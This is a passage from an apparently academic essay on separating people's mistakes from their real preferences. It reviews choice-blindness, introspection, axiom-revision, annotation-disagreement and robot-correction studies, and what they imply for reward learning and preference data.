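In the Game of 24, researchers know the goal and can see where the search went wrong. Choices between gambles are harder to interpret because people may differ in both their goals and their methods. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested whether think-aloud transcripts help find a better model of how each person decides. Seventy-two people thought aloud while making 19 risky choices. A language model then wrote short computer programs as candidate models of each person, trying to improve on its best attempt. It saw only the person's choices in one condition, and both the choices and the transcript in the other.

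The researchers scored each program on ten choices that the language model hadn't seen, using a measure that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. The transcripts led to a better score for 59.7% of participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant.

They also sorted the programs into families. "Integrated utility" programs work out an overall value for each gamble before comparing them. "Explicit comparator" programs compute the two utilities and work directly with the difference. "Rule-based" programs apply conditional rules, such as avoiding any gamble with a large loss. For 69.4% of participants, the best program with transcripts belonged to a different family from the best one without. These changes most often started from the explicit comparator family, from which 57% of participants moved to integrated utility.

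The second result is harder to interpret than the first. With so few choices per person, the search might often choose a different family if it were rerun on the same choices. Xie and colleagues don't report how often that happens, so some of the 69.4% may be due to instability in the search. The fit scores also have a weakness, because the search used the ten unseen choices to pick its best program. Both conditions had this advantage, so the comparison between them is still informative.

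Even a perfect model of how someone makes choices wouldn't show which choices were errors. Suppose someone prefers a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000 to $5 for certain, and says, "Five dollars is nothing. I'd rather have the chance." A program that gives extra weight to small probabilities predicts this choice, and the remark supports that program. But the person might give the chance extra weight because they overestimate how often such long shots pay off, or because they enjoy hoping for a big win. The same program could describe both cases, although an adviser should correct the overestimate and leave the enjoyment alone.

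A transcript can help show that a choice was a mistake if it shows that the person misunderstood the facts. If the person says, "One in a hundred, that's not bad," they have misread the gamble. Under Bernheim's definition, choosing the gamble was a mistake if they would have chosen the $5 after reading it correctly.

### Do people know their own reasons?

In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position, and they described differences in quality that didn't exist. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) draws on this and similar studies to argue that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. On this view, people explain a choice by judging which causes seem plausible, much as a stranger would. Their explanations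 are right when the real cause is noticeable and looks like a sensible reason, and wrong otherwise.

The psychologists Ericsson and Simon replied that the value of a report depends on how researchers obtain it. They argued that people can accurately report information that is in their attention or was there moments ago, which is what researchers ask for when they have people think aloud. When researchers ask "Why did you do that?", the person may never have had the cause in mind and may offer a theory instead. Asking people to explain each step can also change the thinking researchers want to record.

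On this account, the shoppers never attended to position, so they could not report on it accurately. The two sides agree about that case but disagree about whether people know more about their own choices than a well-informed stranger could work out. A recent set of experiments tested this directly.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices, either between rental homes or between movies. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality. Afterward, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with the attribute weights that best fitted each person's choices.

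For homes, the average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For movies it was 0.57. About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower when those people were excluded. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44, and nobody guessed above 0.80.

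People were less accurate about whether they had used shortcuts, such as counting the attributes on which one option was better. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

The researchers then showed each person's choices to a stranger and paid the strangers for accurate answers. The strangers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies. This counts against the strongest reading of Nisbett and Wilson, because people knew something about their own choices that an observer couldn't infer. The evidence isn't conclusive, since people might have drawn on memories of earlier choices. But people with more experience choosing homes or movies were no more accurate, which makes that explanation less likely.

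The conditions were favorable because participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and every attribute was printed in front of them. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports that earlier comparisons of stated and revealed weights typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation in the weights unexplained.

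Morris and colleagues count a report as accurate when it matches the person's behavior, which also limits how useful accurate reports are for finding errors. Such a report would save a lot of time for an observer who has seen only five choices, but an observer who has seen 100 learns little from it. To reveal an error, the person would have to say that their behavior was wrong in some way. The researchers asked participants which strategies people should use for these choices, but left the answers out of their analysis.

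### Reasons for choices nobody made

Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs before asking for their reasons. Participants pointed out only 13% of the swaps. In the other cases, they usually gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

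*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated this with the kind of task that companies use to train language models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI-written answers and explained their choices. Four times for each person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants caught 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, but after the swap praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

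The explanations that followed unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a system that learns from explanations would have no obvious way to filter them out. It would learn that a participant values a quality they had attributed to the answer they had originally rejected.

People may notice more swaps than they mention. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick, participants identified 84% of the swaps and wrongly picked out only about 3% of the other trials. Their pupils had also widened during swaps they didn't mention, which suggests that they had noticed at the time rather than worked it out afterward.

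Ten of the 41 never objected to a swap. Nine of these ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the wrong picture. So people can make up a reason out of politeness. The evidence was weaker for black-and-white faces, where a second group of 23 people later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants detected 19% of swaps immediately and 61% at some point.

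This makes people look more self-aware, but it doesn't make their explanations more reliable. A learner receives the same false reason whether the person is playing along or hasn't noticed the swap. Giving the reason may even help make it true, since people sometimes like the swapped-in option more afterward (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*).

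Choice blindness shows that people can give a convincing reason when no real one exists, but not how often they do so in ordinary life, without swapped photographs. The reasons people give for close decisions are probably the least reliable, since in both of Grassi's experiments people objected to fewer swaps when they had been less confident in their choice. Errors in close cases can also do the most damage. When Wu reversed 30% of the preferences used to train a small reward model, reversing the closest comparisons flipped 40% of the model's judgments, while reversing the clearest ones flipped 23%.

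### What people can report and what they rationalize

False beliefs are among the easiest errors to report. A driver who takes a slower road because they think the fast one is closed is aware of that thought, so they can say it aloud at the time or recall it afterward. They don't need to know that the belief is false or that it caused the choice, since an observer can test both.

People often notice slips because the result differs from what they intended. They can also report slips that never happened. In Grassi's first experiment, some participants objected to some swaps but not others. Most of those who explained their silence said they had thought they pressed the wrong key.

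People find it harder to report limited planning and inattention, because these involve things that never came to mind. The driver can't report ignoring what happens after the third turn if they never thought about it. Thinking aloud helps because the observer can look for what is missing, as with the players who never tried division. Asking directly about the junction sign also helps, but it draws the driver's attention to the sign. The answer then shows what the driver cares about once someone has mentioned the sign, and the earlier inattention still has to be inferred.

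None of these studies tested temptation. A driver can probably tell that the smell of bread influenced them, since they feel the pull consciously. But they also have a motive to give a more respectable reason, such as needing a break from driving. An honest "I couldn't resist" is more informative than "I like pastry", because it shows which side the driver takes in the conflict. It still reflects the driver's view after the event, which Bernheim refuses to favor automatically.

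People rationalize most readily when context effects influence their choices. Few people regard a product's position or its place in a list as a reason to choose it, so they look for a better one. Other influences can also be hard to judge. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a biased algorithm shifted people's answers as much as an accurate one did, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. People also see bias more easily in others than in themselves. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* cites studies in which forensic experts identified much less bias in their own judgments than in other experts' judgments.

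But people are sometimes aware of such influences. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants received advice from sources that they knew were right only half the time. The advice still swayed them, and they said so when asked. They reported more influence when more of these sources agreed with their choice. The researchers had labeled the sources and asked about them specifically, though, which is very different from asking someone why they made a choice. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues point out that surprisingly few studies have directly tested whether people are aware of classic biases such as anchoring.

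A specific question is therefore worth trying, but a driver's denial that route order affects them is only weak evidence that it doesn't. An observer who controls the navigation screen can learn more by changing the order and seeing whether the driver takes a different road.

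## Corrections, revised choices and later regret

Suppose the driver buys a self-driving car. One morning the car heads for the fast road, and the driver corrects it by taking the wheel and turning onto the slow one. On another morning the driver turns onto the slow road, changes their mind after a hundred meters, and goes back, correcting their own choice instead of the car's.

A machine that learns from human corrections is usually designed to assume that the person is right and the machine was wrong. If a driver takes over from a self-driving car because they don't know that the fast road has reopened, the car will learn a preference the driver doesn't have. When people correct themselves, two of their decisions conflict, so at least one probably doesn't serve what they want.

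### How a push becomes evidence

Robot arms often work close enough to people that someone can grab and move them. A traditional controller yields to the push and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to push again next time. Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey, Marcia O'Malley and Anca Dragan instead developed a method in which the robot treats the push as evidence that its objective is wrong. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes the objective as hidden from the robot and each push as an observation of it.

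In the framework of reward-rational choice, the person's options are all the pushes they could make, including none, and each option stands for the path the arm would follow afterward. For a candidate reward r, this gives

P(push | r) ∝ exp(β × [reward of the resulting path under r − effort of pushing]).

Suppose a robot carrying coffee doesn't know whether its owner wants the cup kept low. Lowering the path is worth 2 to an owner who cares and 0 to one who doesn't, pushing the arm down takes 1 unit of effort, and β is 2. If the only options are pushing and doing nothing, an owner who cares will push 88% of the time and an indifferent one 12%. After a push, a robot that began with even odds should be 88% confident that the owner cares. If the owner leaves the arm alone, the robot's confidence should fall to 12%. The second inference is risky because the owner may not be watching.

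Pushes can also change things the person didn't mean to change. Because a robot arm has many joints, someone who pushes it down may accidentally tilt the cup or move it closer to a laptop. If the robot treats every change as intended, the person must make further corrections to undo what it learned. *Physical Interaction as Communication* proposes that the robot learn about only one feature from each push. In a task where people had to correct several features, the robot learned a better final objective this way, made fewer wrong inferences, and left people with less to undo.

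The rule is a simple way to separate a preference from an error in execution. It assumes that people correct one thing at a time, so it could discard part of a push that was meant to change two things.

The robot can also misread a push by considering it in isolation. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) gives the example of a robot carrying a bag of groceries between two arms. The person moves one arm away from an obstacle, which brings it closer to the other arm, and then adjusts the second arm so that the robot holds the bag properly. A robot that learns from the first push alone will conclude that the person wants to squeeze the bag. The paper's method considers the whole sequence and allows for pushes that fix an urgent problem but temporarily work against the long-term goal.

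### Corrections that no known reward explains

Suppose the robot's candidate rewards depend only on the cup's height and the path's length, and its owner pushes the robot sideways, away from a laptop. The push lengthens the path and barely changes the height, so no candidate explains it well. Bayes' rule still divides the robot's confidence among those candidates, so if the push happened to lower the cup slightly, the robot may infer that its owner prefers the cup to be held low.

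*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), led by Andreea Bobu, points out that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this problem. The robot estimates which of its hypotheses is correct, but it should also check whether any of them is. The proposed robot estimates how well its hypotheses can explain what the person did and learns less from actions they explain badly. The researchers applied this method to a robot arm with seven joints, using both people's demonstrations and their pushes on the arm.

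In a Boltzmann model, a low estimate of β can express this lack of confidence. But β usually measures how reliably a person chooses, so a low value could mean either that the person is careless or that the robot's list of features is incomplete. The same ambiguity arose earlier, when a fairly consistent driver appeared to choose at random in a model that included travel time as the only reason for choosing a route.

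Repeated corrections help separate carelessness from preference, because careless pushes should vary in direction, while an owner who wants to protect the laptop will push the arm away each time it comes near. The robot could then ask what it is missing. That question is harder than the ones in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, where the robot already had the relevant feature and could name it. People can also correct a robot by changing its surroundings, perhaps by moving the laptop, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) treats such changes as further evidence.

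However, a person's systematic errors are regular too. If the driver takes the wheel every time the car approaches the fast road, the car's software may infer that a feature is missing and add one for disliking that road. The corrections would not show that the driver wrongly believes that roadworks which ended in spring are still there.

### Letting people reconsider their own choices

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people regard their own inconsistent choices as errors. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

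In the first stage, participants decided which of six standard axioms of decision theory they wanted their choices to follow. The researchers explained the axioms with colored circles standing for unknown lotteries. One axiom requires a person who picks A from A, B and C to pick A from A and B as well. Adopting an axiom meant letting a computer apply it for them instead of making the relevant choice themselves. Since the experimenters might pay them according to this decision, participants had a reason to adopt only axioms they agreed with.

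Some people will accept any rule an experimenter offers, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the reverse of each axiom. The reverse of the rule above requires someone who picks A from all three lotteries to pick B when C is removed. Participants adopted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. Wanting to follow a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

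In the third stage, participants saw each conflict on one screen. For example, suppose someone had chosen among these lotteries:

- Black pays $10 with a 20% chance.
- Gray pays $6 with a 40% chance.
- White pays $7 with a 20% chance.

Participants picked black when black, gray and white were all available, but gray when white was missing. The screen showed them both choices and the rule, and explained in neutral language that the rule implied a different choice. They could change either choice, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

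The table shows what people did, as a percentage of violations. The rows don't always add up to 100 because some people changed both the rule and the choices, or made changes that left a conflict.

| Rule | What it requires | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Make the same choice each time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Removing an option you rejected changes nothing | 78% | 2% | 19% |
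| Transitivity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, choose A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that two lotteries share with another shared part changes nothing | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options changes nothing | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any given prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |
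| All six axioms | | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All reversed axioms | | 20% | 35% | 33% |

### What the revisions show

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the participant later changed it to fit a rule. When revising, participants could see the rule and its consequences together, and the researchers assume that decisions made with this extra information better express what people want. This assumption is normative, because someone who merely enjoys looking consistent would make the same revisions.

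Obedience can't explain everything, because when people resolved a conflict completely by changing one side, they sided with a real axiom 79% of the time but with a reversed one only 36% of the time. Yet some people changed their choices to fit a reversed axiom, which was designed to be unattractive, so some of the 47% may also have been deferring to a rule on the screen.

When people gave up a rule, their mistake was apparently adopting it. They may have liked it in the abstract, then found a case where following it meant choosing something they didn't want. An observer who took the rule as their real preference and "corrected" their choices to fit it would have made them worse off by their own standards.

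The conflicts people left unresolved are harder to interpret. Participants faced six conflicts on average and as many as 22, so they may have left some unresolved because they were tired. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65% at their last. Some people may also have accepted a rule in general but wanted an exception in a particular case.

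Many people probably didn't understand the conflict. 90% of participants adopted dominance, more than any other axiom, and breaking it means accepting a worse chance of winning money and getting nothing in return. Violations of dominance are therefore the clearest errors in the experiment, but people corrected only 29% of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that the three axioms whose violations people corrected least often all involve mixing lotteries or comparing whole distributions of prizes, which may be harder to follow even with an explanation.

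An online version with 500 participants supports this. It tested only the independence axiom, which 75% of participants adopted, while 25% adopted its reverse. When their choices broke the axiom, 31% changed their choices and 24% gave up the axiom. For the reversed axiom, the figures were 31% and 22%. Participants still preferred the axiom to its reverse, but their revisions no longer differed much between the two.

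Participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up the axiom. Those who scored above average did each about equally often. People who kept the axiom also responded faster than those who gave it up. The faster group may have strongly preferred the axiom, or they may have found the lotteries confusing and welcomed a rule for choosing.

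### Explaining a label and judging it later

People who label text to train AI systems often disagree. A disagreement may come from a mistake or from two reasonable readings of the same sentence. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) separated these cases by asking labelers to review their own reasoning.

Four annotators read 500 sentence pairs and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. They could give a pair more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they saw all 1,933 labels and explanations, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a pair's label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

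In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because "the context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", but later rejected that explanation. The first sentence gives only the lowest price, so it doesn't rule out $5. Two other annotators accepted the explanation.

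Leaving out the names was sensible because annotators have less reason to defend an explanation they don't recognize as their own. In the choice-blindness experiments, people often defended a choice they had never made because the experimenter presented it as theirs.

The annotators failed to uphold about 11% of their own explained labels, and 188 of the 500 pairs contained at least one error by this definition. Removing the rejected labels raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement remained, since the average number of different labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50.

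Peers' judgments were a useful but imperfect substitute for those of the annotator who wrote the explanation. Ranking labels by how many peers had accepted their explanations found errors better than any single automatic method, including GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to write and check explanations. This could make the method much cheaper, but a model's rejection of an explanation is not evidence that the annotator would reject it.

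Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed the same data and found that whether someone rejected their own label depended heavily on the person and hardly at all on the sentences. In their model, an annotator one standard deviation above average in this tendency has about 3.3 times the average odds of rejecting a label. That estimate is rough because there were only four annotators, but a person who finds few errors in their own labels may be a lenient judge rather than an accurate annotator.

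Ambiguity had opposite effects on the two measures of error. On pairs that Chew and colleagues classed as ambiguous, the odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times those on other pairs, but the odds that annotators rejected their own labels were about a third lower. The first result partly follows from the method, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguous pairs. The second suggests that people could consider their reading of an ambiguous sentence reasonable even when others disagreed.

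Annotators' habits are also stable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to identify which of the four annotators had written a label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time from a single example and 96% from the average of 50. Random slips would not leave such a pattern. But a stable habit can be an error as well as a point of view. Chew and colleagues suggest, for example, that two annotators might keep agreeing because both give too much weight to words that appear in both sentences.

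### How much disagreement in preference data is error?

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets of these choices. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by apparent cause, allowing more than one cause for each.

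| Apparent cause | First dataset | Second dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an estimate that fewer than 25% of disagreements are purely annotation errors, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. The work it cites concludes that more than 75% are influenced by factors such as style or an unclear request.

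That estimate is less reliable than it looks. The last row of the table refers to mistakes by the language model, not by annotators. One annotator may have noticed a mistake that another missed, or both may have noticed it and weighed it differently. The other rows may include annotators' mistakes, since a disagreement about length can also involve a misreading. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers, without asking the annotators.

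Even a genuine disagreement about style may include mistakes. One annotator may prefer long answers for their detail, while another may choose them because length makes an answer look well researched, and would choose differently after checking the content. Error probably explains only a minority of these disagreements, but the evidence doesn't give a reliable percentage. VariErr's 11% can't be used instead, because it comes from a different task and from sentences selected because people had already disagreed about them. A second round like VariErr's on preference data would give a better estimate.

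### Satisfaction, luck and changed tastes

Another approach is to ask people later how things turned out. In the sword example, the person's truthful regret showed which gift they wanted, but they had not chosen the gift themselves. When people regret their own choice, the regret may reflect the decision, the outcome or a change in the person.

Luck is the simplest reason that later regret may not show whether a choice was a mistake. Suppose two drivers care only about time, and both take a fast road that needs 30 minutes when it is open and 60 when it is closed, instead of a slow road that takes 40. For the first driver, the chance of a closure is 10%, so the fast road takes 33 minutes on average and is the better choice. For the second, the chance is 50% and the average is 45 minutes, so taking the fast road is a mistake. Both drivers will be annoyed when the road is closed and pleased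 when it is open.

If we started with even odds on which driver we were observing, one closure would raise the probability that the choice was a mistake to 83%, and one clear morning would lower it only to 36%. Averaging satisfaction over many trips removes most of this noise, but people make some decisions only once. It can help to ask them whether they would choose the same way again with only the information they had then, although they may find it hard to imagine not knowing the outcome.

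Changed tastes are harder to deal with because more data doesn't remove them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a study in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, workers who ordered late in the afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who ordered just after lunch. If a worker chooses a chocolate bar while hungry and regrets it after lunch, the regret shows that the worker, now full, would rather have had an apple, but not that the earlier choice was a mistake.

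Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, discuss a similar result with heroin addicts, who valued a future dose of a substitute drug more when they were currently deprived. The addicts knew that their present craving had nothing to do with how they would feel when they received the dose, so a false prediction is the likelier explanation. Regret alone could not have distinguished a false prediction from a real change in tastes.

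Kőszegi and Rabin write h(x | X) for how happy someone is after choosing x from the set of options X. Even a perfect measurement of happiness gives this value only for the option the person chose. If the driver chooses the slow road with both roads open, we can't measure how happy they would have been that morning after choosing the fast one.

We could instead compare those mornings with ones when the slow road is closed and the driver has to take the fast one. If the driver is happier on the fast road, choosing the slow road may be a mistake. But perhaps the driver enjoys the fast road only when the bakery isn't an option, and would have felt deprived after passing it up. In that case, stopping at the bakery was the better choice when it was available. Measuring happiness can't distinguish these explanations without a further assumption.

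Kőszegi and Rabin argue that policymakers often need to know only which situation makes people happier. They cite research finding that people likely to smoke were happier where tobacco taxes were higher. A government could use that result without deciding whether smoking was a mistake or whether cheap cigarettes made abstaining unpleasant. Kőszegi and Rabin recommend comparing everyone who faces one set of options with everyone who faces another, because smokers and nonsmokers within one place differ in too many other ways.

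The explanation matters more for an assistant that helps one person. If the driver misjudges how much they will enjoy the pastry, accurate information may help. If the difficulty is having to resist the pastry, the assistant would do better to choose a route that avoids the bakery.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues object to any attempt to recover what people would have chosen without their errors, which they call "preference purification". They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them before the person acts. Economists study the psychology of the shell in detail but just assume that the agent inside is rational.

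The objection applies directly to planners and reward functions. A decomposition assigns all of the person's biases to the planner and leaves a reward function with none. If nothing in the person corresponds to that reward function, there may be no fact about which choices depart from it.

In one example, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, so the difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Removing the "bias" requires a correct valuation, and the experiment gives no reason to think one exists.

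Asking people how satisfied they are may not resolve the inconsistency, because their judgments of their own happiness also depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes, such as failing to find the cheapest tariff when energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices. Anyone can rank those tariffs by price without knowing anything about the customer's psychology, whereas no such ranking exists for a mug.

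Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment suggests one reply. They asked participants whether they wanted to follow the axioms, rather than assuming that rational people do, and let them give up a rule when it conflicted with a choice. In nearly half the violations, people preferred to change their choices, so the standard was their own. This is a good answer for those cases, but a weaker one where participants left the conflict alone. It also can't show that a revised choice reflects a preference the person had all along. Someone who settles on $5 for the mug after seeing both of their valuations may have formed that preference only then.

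Another reply is that Bernheim's definition identifies some mistakes without assuming an inner agent, because its only test is whether a misunderstanding of the options changed the choice. If a student understands the options and would pay at most $3 for a mug but accept no less than $7 to sell it, those choices show only that the mug is worth between $3 and $7 to them.

The objection holds against any method that assumes one consistent preference always lies behind a person's choices, but it is weaker against a method that can conclude no such preference exists. In reward learning, such a method would keep several reward functions when the person doesn't settle on one after reflection, and would avoid actions that are bad under any of them.

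### Errors that survive review

All these methods rely on the person, or someone else, noticing that something is wrong. They work best when the cause of the error is gone by the time of the review. An annotator who clicked the wrong button usually won't make the same mistake when reviewing the item a month later, and a driver who missed an exit realizes it at the next sign. Someone who gave in to temptation may also regret it afterward, although the regret doesn't settle whether to respect their earlier view or their later one.

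A false belief usually lasts, so if we ask the driver to reconsider the slow road, they will rely on the same belief about roadworks and confirm their choice. Context effects can also last if the review presents the options in the same order. People are no more likely to revise a choice caused by such an error than one that expresses a real preference, so their confirmation doesn't help us distinguish the two.

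Suppose a choice is equally likely to be an error or a genuine preference, and people accidentally revise 5% of the choices that reflect genuine preferences. If a review catches half of all errors, a choice left unchanged still has a 34% chance of being an error. If the review catches only a tenth, the chance is 49%, barely below the original 50%. The violations of dominance show that a review can miss most of even the clearest errors.

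To catch persistent errors, a review has to change something about how the person decides. It could give the driver the current road report, or show an annotator the explanations of people who chose another label. VariErr showed annotators such explanations, which may be why they caught as many errors as they did. Peers can also judge an annotator's labels. In VariErr, peers rejected labels on 258 of the 500 pairs, while annotators rejected their own on 188. Some of the extra rejections probably caught persistent errors, and others may have removed a reasonable minority reading. If all four annotators shared a bad habit, such as relying on matching words, they would have approved each other's mistakes.

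## Hypothetical and counterfactual questions

An observer can ask the driver a hypothetical question, such as "Which road would you take if the screen listed the routes in a different order?" An honest answer reveals one more part of the driver's policy. But the impossibility theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, so the answer alone can't separate errors from preferences.

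The answer to a hypothetical question is useful when the question changes one factor but not the outcomes. Suppose the driver would take the slow road if an hour-long route headed the list, and the fast road otherwise. The list doesn't change the travel times or the view. If the order of the list also doesn't affect what the driver wants, one of these choices must be an error, unless the driver values the two roads equally.

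That "if" is a normative assumption. Writing f₁ and f₂ for the two versions of the list, it says that

R(s, a, f₁) = R(s, a, f₂) for every action a.

This excludes the greedy and anti-greedy decompositions, because their rewards would have to change with the list to favor or disfavor whatever the driver did. It doesn't exclude the indifferent decomposition, whose reward is zero for every list, or the sensible decomposition with its signs reversed. To learn from the comparison which road was the mistake, the observer also has to assume that the driver chooses better in one condition than in the other.

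People's answers also vary somewhat at random, so one changed answer could be noise. Researchers usually deal with this by asking many people and randomly assigning them to conditions.

### Three versions of anchoring

Armstrong uses anchoring to show how much depends on judging a factor irrelevant. He imagines three versions of the experiment and predicts that people would behave similarly in each, though he hasn't run them. For example, people in every version might offer $8 for a product in one condition and $12 in the other.

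| What happens before the offer | Armstrong's view of the gap |
| --- | --- |
| The person hears a low or a high random number | A bias |
| The seller insults or compliments the person | Somewhere in between |
| The seller does the same, and the person knows that the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world | Perfectly rational |

The offers are the same in all three rows, so they can't explain the different verdicts. Armstrong traces the verdicts to the stories people tell about themselves, in which strong emotions and the opinion of others count as real sources of preference. A typical anchoring experiment takes place in a calm room where neither is involved, so observers conclude that the number can only have caused a mistake. By contrast, people don't think it irrational to prefer cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because they accept that appetite and the time of day matter.

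Our beliefs about human psychology lead us to dismiss the idea that people simply enjoy being swayed by numbers, but we are much less sure of those beliefs for the private insult than for the random number.

### Choosing again with better information

Information is one of the safer factors to vary. Bernheim distinguishes direct judgments, which concern outcomes people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, which concern the things that lead to those outcomes. Telling Norma what two closed boxes contain should change only her indirect judgment about which box to choose, not her direct judgment between apples and pears.

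Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, applied this idea to lightbulbs. A compact fluorescent bulb saved about $5 a year compared with an incandescent one, or about $40 over its rated life. Yet in 2010, Americans had put fluorescent bulbs in only 28% of the household sockets that could hold them. Buyers might have disliked the bulbs or overlooked the running costs.

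A nationally representative online sample chose between incandescent and fluorescent bulbs at a range of prices, with real money at stake. The researchers then gave a randomly selected group information about energy costs, and everyone chose again. Before the information, people valued the fluorescent bulb at $2.90 more than the incandescent. The information raised what they would pay for the fluorescent by $2.30 on average, and its market share rose by about 12 percentage points. But many people would still pay substantially more for the incandescent, and the researchers concluded that poor information and inattention might justify a subsidy of about $3 for fluorescents but not a ban on incandescents.

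This conclusion treats the change in a person's choice as the size of their mistake. For that to be right, the information has to reach everyone who lacked it, draw their full attention to energy costs, and have no other effect. Allcott and Taubinsky call this a "pure nudge" and say that assuming it is perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. The $2.30 estimate is too high if some people switched to please the experimenters, and too low if some ignored the information.

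In a second experiment, at a home improvement store, giving shoppers information had no statistically significant effect on what they bought. They may already have learned about energy costs from other information in the store, which would have left less error to correct. Or the busy surroundings may have distracted them from the message, so that their errors remained.

The people who kept choosing incandescents may also have been making an error. Someone who fully understands the savings but gives too little weight to future money would make the same choice.

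### Experts as a benchmark

A researcher can look at what well-informed people already choose instead of informing people. In 2013, an American pharmacy chain sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 of its own, with the same dose and active ingredient, for $1.99. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) matched household purchase records with a survey of shoppers' knowledge and occupations. The average household chose national brands for 26% of its headache remedies, while pharmacists chose them 9% of the time.

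Chefs showed a similar pattern, choosing store brands for 77% of their purchases of salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average consumer. Knowing the active ingredients of painkillers didn't predict buying store-brand salt, which counts against the idea that well-informed people are just thriftier.

The benchmark works only if experts and other shoppers would get the same benefit from a brand. To make this more plausible, Bronnenberg and colleagues compared people with similar incomes who shopped at the same chain, in the same market and at the same time. Expertise also mattered among people who weren't currently employed, so free samples at work can't explain the whole difference.

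A placebo effect would be harder to rule out. If believing that Bayer is better makes it work better, a shopper who believes this gets a benefit for the extra money that a pharmacist wouldn't, and correcting the belief could leave the shopper worse off.

The method doesn't always find mistakes. Across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef lowered the probability of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. In most categories, even chefs were willing to pay more for national brands, which suggests that many ordinary shoppers buy them because they prefer them.

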